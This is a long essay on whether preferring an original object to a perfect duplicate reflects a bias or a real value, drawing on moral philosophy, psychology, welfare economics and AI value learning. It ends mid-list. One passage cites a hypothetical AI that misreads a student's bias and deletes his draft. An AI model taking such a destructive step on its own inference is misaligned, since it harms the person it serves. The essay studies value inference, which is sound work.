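In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the moments when they bear on a desire, without anyone telling her what is worth wanting. Brandt counted the desire as rational if it survived this process and irrational if it faded. The ring's owner would picture the scan and the matching scratches every time she felt drawn to the original.

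In a 1986 article, Peter Railton imagined an adviser instead. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's view, a person's good is what her informed self would want her to want, given her actual situation, feelings, and weaknesses.

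In 1989, David Lewis proposed that valuing a thing means desiring to desire it, and that something is a value if people would value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. The owner would have to imagine in detail living with each ring, then ask whether she wants to keep wanting the original.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) is more demanding. Smith held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together. Smith also thought all fully rational people would converge on what to want for any given situation. They would have to agree that someone in the owner's position should prefer her ring, even if they didn't want it for themselves.

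In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) looks for a goal that a superintelligent AI could safely pursue. He starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred has to consider what he would choose if he knew that. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to humanity, asking what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where those wishes agree.

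Yudkowsky also counts people's wishes about their own desires. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave that desire out. By the same reasoning, if an owner wished she didn't have a certain feeling about the ring, she could ask him to leave that feeling out.

### What the facts would change

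An owner who prefers the original only because she believes it holds some residue of her husband's touch is in Fred's position. All five theories would normally discount her preference once she learned that the gold contains no such residue.

If she wants the ring because it was at the wedding, learning how accurate the machine is won't change her preference. Imagining the wedding more vividly, as Lewis asks, might even make her want the original more.

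An owner with both motives might reinterpret her old belief and say it is enough that her husband really did touch this ring. A critic could call this a rationalization, but the theories are about what she would want after learning the facts, however she came to want it.

### Feelings that outlast a belief

People often keep a preference after they give up the belief behind it, contrary to the assumption so far. The Chicago Maroon reports that students at the University of Chicago avoid stepping on a seal in the floor of a campus building, although they know doing so won't affect whether they graduate.

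Psychologists often describe such cases with a fast, intuitive system and a slower one that checks its answers. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, Risen (2016) argues that noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps. People can recognize that a superstitious feeling makes no sense and still act on it, which she calls acquiescence. She and Daniel Walco later tested this in four studies, on topics including lottery tickets, blackjack and football coaching. Walco suggests in an Association for Psychological Science article that people give in when ignoring the intuition seems worse than ignoring reason, or when they can tell themselves that this case is special.

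The best evidence about contagion comes from Rozin, Grant and colleagues' *Head versus heart* (2007). They asked students and people waiting for jury duty to imagine wearing a sweater alone in their room for three hours. In one version, a convicted murderer had worn the sweater for a day. In the other, nobody had worn it, but someone had printed "convicted murderer" on the label. Both sweaters had since been thoroughly washed. Some participants rated how they would feel, some chose between that sweater and an ordinary one, and others said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it. The table gives the share of each group who showed no aversion.

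| Group and sweater | Rating | Choice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, worn by murderer | 23% | 11% | 57% |
| Students, label only | 30% | 36% | 55% |
| Jurors, worn by murderer | 17% | 13% | 66% |
| Jurors, label only | 24% | 15% | 69% |

Some people may have disliked the worn sweater because of its true history, but that can't explain the reaction to a label in an earlier experiment that Rozin and colleagues describe. People watched a researcher pour sugar into two bottles and then chose which one to label "sodium cyanide". Most were then more reluctant to drink from that bottle. *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* reports some reluctance even when the label read "not sodium cyanide".

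Most people in the money groups would pay nothing to avoid the sweater, but their answers may not reflect their informed preference. Rozin and colleagues suggest that people may follow a rule against paying to avoid feelings they consider irrational, and point out that refusing to pay even a trivial sum to avoid real discomfort is itself a little irrational. Thinking about money also doesn't always make people less superstitious. In three experiments in *Positive fortune telling enhances men's financial risk taking*, participants generally said they did not believe in fortune telling, but men took more financial risks after hearing a favorable fortune.

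Ideally, researchers would measure how strongly people prefer an original, convince them that it contains nothing special, and then measure again. No such study seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from debriefings, in which researchers tell participants that part of an experiment was fake.

Miketta and Friese (2024), in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, had 85 students play an online game of catch in which the other two players were secretly a computer program. The program stopped throwing the ball to some students. Half the students learned the truth before rating their mood, and all of those told confirmed that they understood nobody had really excluded them. In that half, the excluded students still reported a less positive mood than the included ones, averaging 2.08 versus 2.46 on a five-point scale. Among students who had not yet learned the truth, the averages were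 1.91 and 2.37. In a second study, some effects lasted more than a day.

Beliefs can change much faster. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led 52% of participants to believe in an event that never happened to them. Right after the debriefing, 6.8% still believed in it. False memories of the event declined more slowly, from 13.8% of participants to 11% right after the debriefing and 6% three days later. In *Debriefing works*, most people who still remembered a false story a week after a debriefing about fake news no longer believed it.

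These experiments concern brief deceptions, so they are a poor guide to a feeling about a ring that someone has worn for thirty years. They do make it plausible that the owner could stop believing in a residue and still feel that the duplicate lacks something. The five theories would then give different advice:

- **Brandt:** If the feeling survived enough vivid reminders, it would count as rational, even though it began with a false belief.
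- **Railton:** Her adviser might tell her to keep the original, because she would feel uneasy wearing the duplicate.
- **Lewis:** If she wished she could stop feeling this way, the feeling would not be one of her values.
- **Smith:** The feeling would probably not survive the effort to make her desires fit together.
- **Yudkowsky:** The AI would leave the feeling out if she didn't want it to count.

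An owner who still prefers the original after learning the facts isn't necessarily acquiescing in Risen's sense, which would require her to think she is making a mistake. If she wants the ring because it was at the wedding, she probably doesn't think so. Researchers should therefore ask people both whether they still have the preference and whether it seems silly to them.

### Is it made of the same atoms?

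Full information includes physics, and some of it threatens the history-based preference too. The owner may think her ring contains the particular gold atoms that were at the wedding, while the duplicate contains other atoms of the same kind. Yudkowsky argues in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (2008) that there is no such difference. If someone instantly swapped two helium atoms in a balloon, the result would be exactly the same physical state. The particle physicist Strassler (2025), in *Elementary Particles Do Not Exist (Part 1)*, likewise describes electrons and photons as ripples in fields rather than tiny balls.

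Experiments support the claim about particles. Quantum theory gives each way of reaching an outcome an amplitude, a number that can be positive, negative or complex. To get a probability, physicists add the amplitudes and then square the sum if two ways lead to the same final state, but square each amplitude and then add the results if they lead to different states.

When two identical photons arrive at the same moment from opposite sides of a half-silvered mirror, each can pass through or bounce off. One photon ends up on each side if both pass through or if both bounce. If it mattered which photon was which, these would be two different outcomes, each with a probability of 1/4, so the photons would separate half the time. Quantum theory treats them as one outcome, with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2 that add up to zero, so the photons should always leave on the same side. Hong, Ou and Mandel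 ran this experiment in 1987 and found that they almost always did.

In *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity*, Yudkowsky argues that being made of the same atoms can't decide whether an exact duplicate of you on Mars would really be you. The same reasoning applies to rings. An owner who wants the original ring only because it contains the same atoms wants something that, on this view, doesn't exist.

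But she can say that she wants the ring with a particular path through the world. One piece of gold was on her hand at the ceremony, stayed there for thirty years and is now on the table. The other came out of the machine this morning. Those are different physical events, and they left different traces in the world around the rings. People on the shore can follow a wave across a lake even though the water in it keeps changing. Yudkowsky himself allows for this kind of continuity, writing "Look to the regularity of physics, if you seek a source of continuity." A reader of his article on personal identity replied that science doesn't rule out tying a person's identity to a continuous path through space.

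A critic can answer that the duplicate also has a causal path back to the wedding, since the scanner copied its scratches from the original. Yudkowsky thinks a path like this can preserve everything important about a person, which is why he thinks people could survive as computer models of their brains. The owner has to reply that she wants the piece of gold that was at the wedding, and that this matters more to her than the information in the scratches. A physical description of both paths wouldn't settle which one she should care about.

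### When the thing someone wants isn't in the new theory

Giving up "the same atoms" is a small example of what de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A person or machine defines its goals in terms of its model of the world. If a better model doesn't contain those terms, the agent can no longer tell which outcomes meet its goals. In de Blanc's example, a machine has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

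De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into the terms of the old one. If U is the function that scores old states and φ is the translation, the agent scores a new state by applying φ and then U. To find φ, his program searches for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will observe.

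De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It thinks the corridor has four squares, then learns that there are five. The program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent still wanted to reach the right-hand end, as most people would expect. He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

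The method could fail for the two rings if both models describe only what the rings are like now. Swapping the original and the duplicate would then change no predictions, and nothing in de Blanc's formula would stop the translation from attaching the owner's preference to the wrong ring. If the models also include the wedding and the copying, swapping the rings would make the predictions less accurate, because the rings have different histories.

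People seem to handle such changes fairly well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is because human values aren't defined at the lowest level of description. Someone who learns that a table is mostly ripples in fields doesn't stop wanting a table. Similarly, "the ring I was married in" isn't defined in terms of particles, so the owner can go on using the phrase after she learns that atoms have no individual identities.

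Deciding whether to translate a term or drop it is harder. "The same ring" has a good replacement in the ring's path. A residue of her husband's touch has no physical replacement, so the obvious choice is to drop it, though a generous translator could reinterpret "something of him is in it" as "he touched it". That claim is true, and it would turn an essence-based preference into a history-based one. De Blanc thinks researchers should find out how people actually reinterpret their values. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether the generous translation preserves what the owner wanted or replaces it.

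### Why listen to the informed self?

Some philosophers doubt that the preferences of a fully informed version of the owner should settle the question. In a 1994 article, David Sobel questioned whether such a person is possible. To compare two lives properly, she would need to know what each is like from the inside, but part of what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. The owner can't fully know how it feels to wear a duplicate without realizing it while also knowing that it is a duplicate. She could try each life in turn and forget it before the next, but she would eventually have to remember them all together, and it isn't clear that she could then judge them fairly.

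Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even if a fully informed version of the owner could exist, the owner might have no reason to defer to her. Taking in that much information would change her personality, and her reactions might seem alien to the real owner. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a similar worry by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract question about a simulated board. Teaching the hunter-gatherer enough to share that interest might replace his values instead of revealing them.

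These objections are strongest when the informed self is very different from the actual one. Learning that the gold contains no residue wouldn't make the owner a very different person. Yudkowsky calls this difference "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. He thinks someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily accept.

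David Enoch asked in 2005 why these theories idealize a person's attitudes at all. People make sure a watch has a good battery because it is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, the reading could not be wrong. Many of these theories hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her. Enoch argued that these theories need some other justification for improving the attitudes first.

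Sobel defends idealizing desires in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. He agrees that on views that do this, the relevant desires ground what is good for a person and don't merely track it. Roughly, he argues that people want things as they really are, so understanding an option accurately helps ensure that they desire that option and not something imaginary. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

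Sobel's defense works well for the simplest correction. The owner who wants a residue wants a ring that doesn't exist, and she can recognize this by her own standards without a general theory of idealization. The defense helps less in settling how much a wedding thirty years ago should matter to her, because she can understand both rings perfectly and still have to decide.

### Reflection can end in different places

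The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2021, is sympathetic to idealization but doubts that it gives one authoritative answer. People who eventually learn the same things could still end up with different values if they learn them in a different order. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her ideal self would read it. She might call its effect brainwashing now, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes.

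Something similar could happen to the ring's owner. Suppose she spends a year clearing out her late mother's house, which is full of keepsakes that nobody wants, and then a year working in an archive. She may see the archive as more clutter. If she had worked in the archive first, she might have kept half of her mother's things. Neither experience would teach her anything false, but their order might greatly change how much she cares about her original ring.

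She could try to avoid this by choosing the best way to reflect. But Carlsmith points out that facts alone don't settle which way is best, or how to resolve a conflict between two things she values. If she chooses by her present attitudes, she may be torn about that too, and she would be treating them as if they couldn't be wrong. If she chooses by the attitudes she would have after reflecting, she first needs to know which way of reflecting to use. Any of them could lead her to endorse it, since she would probably be glad of whatever process gave her the values she ended up with.

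Different routes of reflection might still lead to the same conclusions, or at least to some of the same ones, and Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously. Nearly all of them should lead the ring's owner to conclude that there is no residue in the gold. Many would probably also leave her with some wish to keep the ring from her wedding, since no fact about the machine counts against it. They could easily lead her to different conclusions about how strong that wish should be, and so about whether she should pay a plumber to recover the ring from a drain.

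Yudkowsky says an extrapolation has "spread" when it is unpredictable or could go several ways. If there is too much spread, he wants a young AI to stop and leave the problem to its programmers rather than guess. He also suggested treating warnings differently from instructions. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody now understands, that may not justify filling the world with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He later withdrew this rule from the core of his proposal because he worried that such rules would make the system too hard to improve.

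If the ring's owner can't predict whether she would care about the original after more reflection, she has little reason to spend her savings on recovering it. She does have a reason not to let anyone melt it in the meantime, because the machine could make another duplicate later but not another ring that was at her wedding.

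## When choices conflict, which ones should count toward welfare?

Economists usually try to judge welfare from what people actually choose, rather than guess what they would want after ideal reflection. They count a change as good for someone if it gives her what she would have chosen herself. This works well only if her choices are consistent, and often they aren't.

### What is a mug worth?

The best-known conflict is over the value of a coffee mug. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices. Buyers said whether they would pay each price for a mug. Choosers, who also had no mug, said whether they would rather receive a mug or each amount of money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers,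 $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers.

Sellers and choosers faced the same alternatives, going home with a mug or with some cash, yet the sellers' figure was more than twice as high. This is the endowment effect, and it also occurs when no money is involved. In another experiment, 89% of students who had received a mug kept it when they could swap it for a chocolate bar, while only 10% of those who had received the chocolate swapped it for a mug. When a third class simply chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

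Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain why people trade less than economic theory predicts. In one experiment, students first traded tokens that the researchers would redeem for fixed sums, and they made about as many trades as theory predicted. When they traded mugs under the same rules, theory predicted eleven trades in each round, but they made between one and four.

Students selling a mug they had just been given valued it at $7, while students free to choose one valued it at $3. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that receiving a mug rather than being free to choose one is hardly a good reason to double its price. But this doesn't tell us whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' figure is too low. Nebel's defense of value conservatism might justify some reluctance to part with what one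 has, though hardly for a mug received a few minutes ago.

The ring owner's refusal of the duplicate may resemble this effect, but Kahneman and colleagues expected an owner to sell readily if she could easily get a perfect substitute for less. They also distinguished the instant effect they found from the sentimental attachment that can build up over years. If the owner cared only about not losing a ring of this kind, the duplicate would make up for the loss.

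Inertia is a more serious rival explanation. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia. Over 85% would keep it rather than swap it for a quarter from the other city, even though swapping would take almost no effort. Gal argues that people need a motive to change anything, and that an equally good outcome doesn't give them one. He suggests that someone may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7, and so keeps whichever she has. In that case, neither $3 nor $7 is the mug's true worth.

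Inertia could easily explain why someone refuses to swap her ring for a perfect copy. It is a weaker explanation if she would also refuse the copy plus several hundred dollars, or would pay to reverse a swap that had already happened. Experimenters who ask only whether people would accept a copy can't tell inertia from attachment.

### Following choices only where they agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that economists follow a person's choices where they agree and accept that there is no answer where they conflict. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the menu. The ancillary condition, d, is anything else about the situation that might affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as which option carries the label "status quo". C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation.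 They then define "better" roughly as follows:

**x P\* y** if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) whose menu includes both x and y.

In words, x is better for her than y if she never chooses y when she could have x.

This definition can't produce a circular ranking, in which a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. Under such a ranking, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a better option would always be available, but she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other method can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling what a person chose.

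Suppose one person would behave like the median seller when she owns the mug and like the median chooser when she doesn't. This is a simplification, because the experiment compared different people. In both conditions she prefers the mug to $2 and $8 to the mug, so the mug is better for her than $2 and worse than $8. But she would choose the mug over $5 if she owned it and the $5 if she didn't. So the method doesn't rank the mug against any sum between $3.12 and $7.12, and it is of little use to someone who has broken her mug and wants to know whether $5 is fair compensation.

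An analyst can settle more questions about which option makes a person better off by excluding some of her choices from the evidence, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. They would exclude choices in which she misunderstood her options, perhaps because she wasn't paying attention or wrongly predicted the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in other situations.

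Pruning discards choices made by people who misunderstood their options, so it doesn't help with the mug experiment, where nobody seems to have misunderstood them. It would discard the choice of an owner who prefers her original ring because she believes it holds a residue that a perfect copy would lack, since she has misunderstood the options. If she wants the ring because it was at her wedding, she has made no such mistake, and her choice should count.

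### Is the wedding part of the ring?

Even when an owner makes no mistake, the conclusion about her welfare depends on how the analyst describes her options. Suppose she turns down the duplicate plus $200. If the analyst treats a ring's past as part of the good, the owner consistently chooses the original over the duplicate plus $200, so the original is better for her.

Another analyst might describe rings only by their present physical features and treat their past as an ancillary condition. On this description, she has chosen a ring over the same ring plus $200. But she would also accept $200 if she could keep the original, and so choose the ring plus $200 over the ring alone. These choices conflict, so the method doesn't rank the two options. If the analyst excludes the first choice as a confusion, he will conclude that she would be better off with the duplicate and the money.

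Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding whether a feature belongs to an object by asking whether it would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, but "the snack I chose on Monday" becomes something different if an official chooses it. By this test, the ring's presence at the wedding is part of the ring, because the ring was there whether the owner, her daughter or a judge decides who gets it. But Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to use other criteria. They also warn against including every feature in the description, because then no object would appear on two menus and people's choices would provide almost no guidance.

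The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter rule in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains isn't the same outcome as staying at home after turning down Rome, since only the first is cowardly.

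If people could always divide outcomes this way, nobody could ever be inconsistent. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this rule, the original and the duplicate are different goods only if it is rational to prefer one of them. The owner and her critic disagree about whether it is, so the economist has to answer that question before she can list the options. Infante and colleagues quote the economist Michael Bacharach on the general problem: "For decision theory, there are no unproblematically given 'same things'."

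Broome's rule makes the owner's task easier, though. She only has to show that preferring the original isn't irrational, not that the original is better. Her critic has to show that reason requires her to be indifferent between two rings with different pasts. Such a claim is plausible for two quarters from different mints, at least for someone who only wants to spend them, but it is much harder to defend for a ring from someone's wedding.

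### Looking for the preference behind the errors

Many economists want to judge a person's welfare even when that person's choices conflict. They treat inconsistent choices as the result of errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Economists hope this form of idealization will produce one consistent preference ranking for each person.

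Infante and colleagues doubt that it will. In their example, Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except for having Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about how each food would taste and affect his health. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error in reasoning if he takes it. Economists who assume that he must have one fixed preference are imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a faulty psychological shell. But they haven't explained how this inner agent would reach its preferences.

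Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. An analyst can rank the tariffs by price without knowing the customer's tastes, but no such ranking exists for the mug.

For the ring's owner, purification has the same limit as pruning. A SuperReasoner version of her wouldn't believe in a residue, but her intelligence and self-control would give her no reason to conclude that the wedding doesn't matter.

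*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. On this account, purification doesn't need an inner rational agent. This may answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't settle which attitudes to change when they conflict. A student whose two prices for a mug differ could make them consistent by raising one or lowering the other. The ring's owner may have nothing to change, because someone who always prefers the original is consistent.

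Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, would stop looking for true preferences. He argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that it is in people's interest to have more opportunities to get what they might want, whether or not their preferences are consistent. By this standard, a jeweler who honestly offers the owner both rings has served her well whichever she takes. Likewise, if someone is free to buy a mug at $3 and refuse to sell it at $5, an economist doesn't need to determine what it is worth to her.

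Sugden's approach is attractive when people can choose for themselves. It is less helpful to a court setting damages for a melted ring, because the owner can no longer choose the original. Anyone using the approach must also decide whether the original and a duplicate count as different options, because adding the duplicate to a menu that already includes the original gives the owner a new opportunity only if they do.

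### Making policy before the question is settled

Officials and companies often have to act without knowing whether a pattern of choice reflects a preference or a mistake. *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, by Goldin and Reck, studies this problem for defaults, which are what people get if they do nothing. Suppose an insurer replaces lost rings with perfect duplicates unless customers fill in a form asking for a search, and few do. The form may be a real burden, or people may overlook it.

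If the form is a real burden, the insurer should choose a default that suits most customers, so that few need to fill it in. If people are overlooking the form, the insurer should get everyone to make an active choice. Goldin and Reck find that it is impossible to determine the best policy without knowing which explanation is right. Their answer also depends on whether people choose well when they do choose, so making an owner decide would help her less if she still believed in a residue.

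Predicting choices better won't necessarily show which ones should count toward welfare. *Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) explains that economists can often make puzzling behavior look rational by adding a term to the person's utility function. That term may represent a loss she really suffers, or it may just make the model fit. Similarly, an economist could predict an owner's choices perfectly by adding a liking for originals to her utility function, but that wouldn't establish that she is better off with the original.

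Another approach is to work out the consequences of both answers. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2026) studies people who judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, as the sellers seemed to do once they had a mug. The evidence comes from German workers' decisions about when to retire, with the official retirement age as the reference point. If judging outcomes this way is a bias, some effects on workers that would otherwise count toward welfare should not. In an appendix, Reck and Seibold simulate reforms assuming it is a bias and assuming it is not.

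Reck and Seibold found that slightly raising the official retirement age would improve welfare, but that the effects of paying people to retire later were ambiguous. If the same policy is better under both assumptions, an official can adopt it without deciding whether people are biased. Otherwise, measuring the tendency more precisely won't be enough to choose a policy, because Reck and Seibold treat whether it is a bias as a value judgment that the analyst has to make.

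### Letting people correct their own choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let the people making the choices judge whether they had made a mistake. Their experiment with 110 participants, mostly students, had three stages:

1. Participants read six rules of consistent choice and said whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. One was transitivity, which says that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C.
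2. They chose between lotteries, some of which the researchers had designed to tempt people into breaking the rules.
3. They saw where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was.

About 85% of participants accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted rules that said the opposite, so participants weren't just agreeing with whatever they were shown. But people who accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who didn't accept it. Participants resolved 47% of the 468 conflicts between accepted rules and lottery choices by changing their choices, and 13% by giving up the rule. They left 37% unresolved. In the remaining 3%, they did both or made changes that still broke the rule.

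Two studies from 2026 give less support to the idea that most violations are mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people see their violations of only two of the six rules as mistakes. Those two are transitivity and the rule that removing an option someone didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complicated rules even after someone points them out.

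Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design more. They left out the opposite rules, because including them may have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could easily see when they might regret a choice, since avoiding regret is a possible reason to break a rule. People could then revise every choice that could have broken a rule. Of the violations that could be clearly classified, nearly 70% were intentional and about 30% were mistakes.

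The share of choices that people disown therefore seems to depend on how researchers ask. Bernheim and Rangel had warned that when someone chooses which of her earlier choices to keep, she is making one more choice under particular conditions, and an analyst who gives it special authority is making a judgment that her choices can't justify. Their objection seems right if only the wording has changed. But if she has noticed a contradiction she had missed before, her revised choice is better informed, which is a good reason to give it more weight.

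Researchers could adapt this procedure to originals. They could ask people whether they accept the rule that things alike in every present respect are interchangeable, then ask whether they would swap a headache tablet, a moon rock and their own wedding ring for perfect duplicates. Anyone who accepted the rule but refused a swap could then change either answer. The test would be fairer if the researchers also reminded people where each object had been, since Herweg and colleagues' results suggest that people are more likely to reject a rule when they can see a reason to. An owner who then gave up the rule to keep her ring would be treating its past as part of what she values. If she accepted the duplicate, she would be treating her earlier refusal as a mistake.

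## Can an AI tell bias from value by watching what people choose?

An economist who doubts a choice can ask the person to reconsider it. An AI that learns from purchase records may have to infer what people want from their behavior alone. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a machine learns by trial and error to get high scores. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

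Inferring what people value from their choices can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

To get from behavior to reward, an algorithm needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. It could assume that they always choose the best option, but most people sometimes slip. Many algorithms therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. For a choice between the original ring and the duplicate, the formula is:

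**P(original) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD))**

D is how much better off the owner would be with the original, after paying for it, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If D is $200 and β is 0.01 per dollar, she picks the original 88% of the time.

Economists use the same formula for single choices, but they assume, as Rawat and Rust explain, that the person chose the best option every time, for reasons the researcher couldn't always observe. So when the owner takes the duplicate in the other 12% of cases, an AI researcher may call it a mistake and an economist may call it a taste, and the formula fits her choices equally well either way.

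Many human errors are also systematic, not random. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An AI that attributed the delay to the wrong bias, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, might conclude that he enjoys writing late into the night and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

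### Splitting behavior into wants and errors

Perhaps an AI could avoid guessing about people's errors by inferring the errors and the rewards together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't support this. They describe a person using three things:

- **The policy, π**, is what she would do in every possible situation.
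- **The reward, R**, is what she wants.
- **The planner, p**, is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her beliefs, skills and biases.

Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the AI already knows the whole policy. It still has to find p and R, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to say what they are.

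Any reward can be made to fit the behavior of the ring's owner. Suppose someone claims that she wants only to collect teaspoons. He can pair this reward with a planner that ignores it and always produces her actual behavior. On this account, she wears the ring, and calls a plumber when it falls down the drain, because she is very bad at pursuing teaspoons. More observations can't refute him, because the AI already knows what she would do in every situation.

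The following pairs also fit any behavior:

1. She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behavior anyway.
2. She wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes scores 1, every other action scores 0, and her planner picks the highest score.
3. She wants to avoid everything she does, and her planner always picks the lowest score.

Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The owner will call the plumber if she wants her ring back and is fairly good at getting what she wants, but also if she wants to be rid of it and is just as good at getting the opposite of what she wants.

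### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The teaspoon theory looks needlessly complicated, so an AI that preferred simple explanations might seem safe from it. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

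1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other. That step takes very little code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the three odd pairs listed above consists of the policy plus a little extra code. For example, the pair in which she wants nothing needs only a reward of zero and an instruction to follow the policy.
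3. The odd pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. Reversing a pair only means adding two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its reversed version are about equally simple.

The argument requires a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the odd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias and why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But even if they are wrong and the sensible pair is the simplest of all, its reversed version is almost as simple.

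Nobody seriously believes that the owner hates her ring, and people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this because they share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and think programmers have to build them into an AI, because it can't learn them from behavior alone. Shared assumptions help with the teaspoons, but they help less with perfect duplicates, where people's assumptions differ.

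### Three explanations for $900

Suppose a dealer has recovered the owner's stolen ring and also has a perfect duplicate, and he tells her truthfully which is which. She will pay up to $900 more for the original. An AI could explain this with any of three models:

- **History:** She values having the ring from her wedding at $900, and she knows which ring that is.
- **Residue:** The wedding adds nothing to a ring's value for her. She would pay $1,000 extra for a ring that held something of her husband's touch, and she is 90% sure that only the original does. Her premium is 0.9 × $1,000 = $900.
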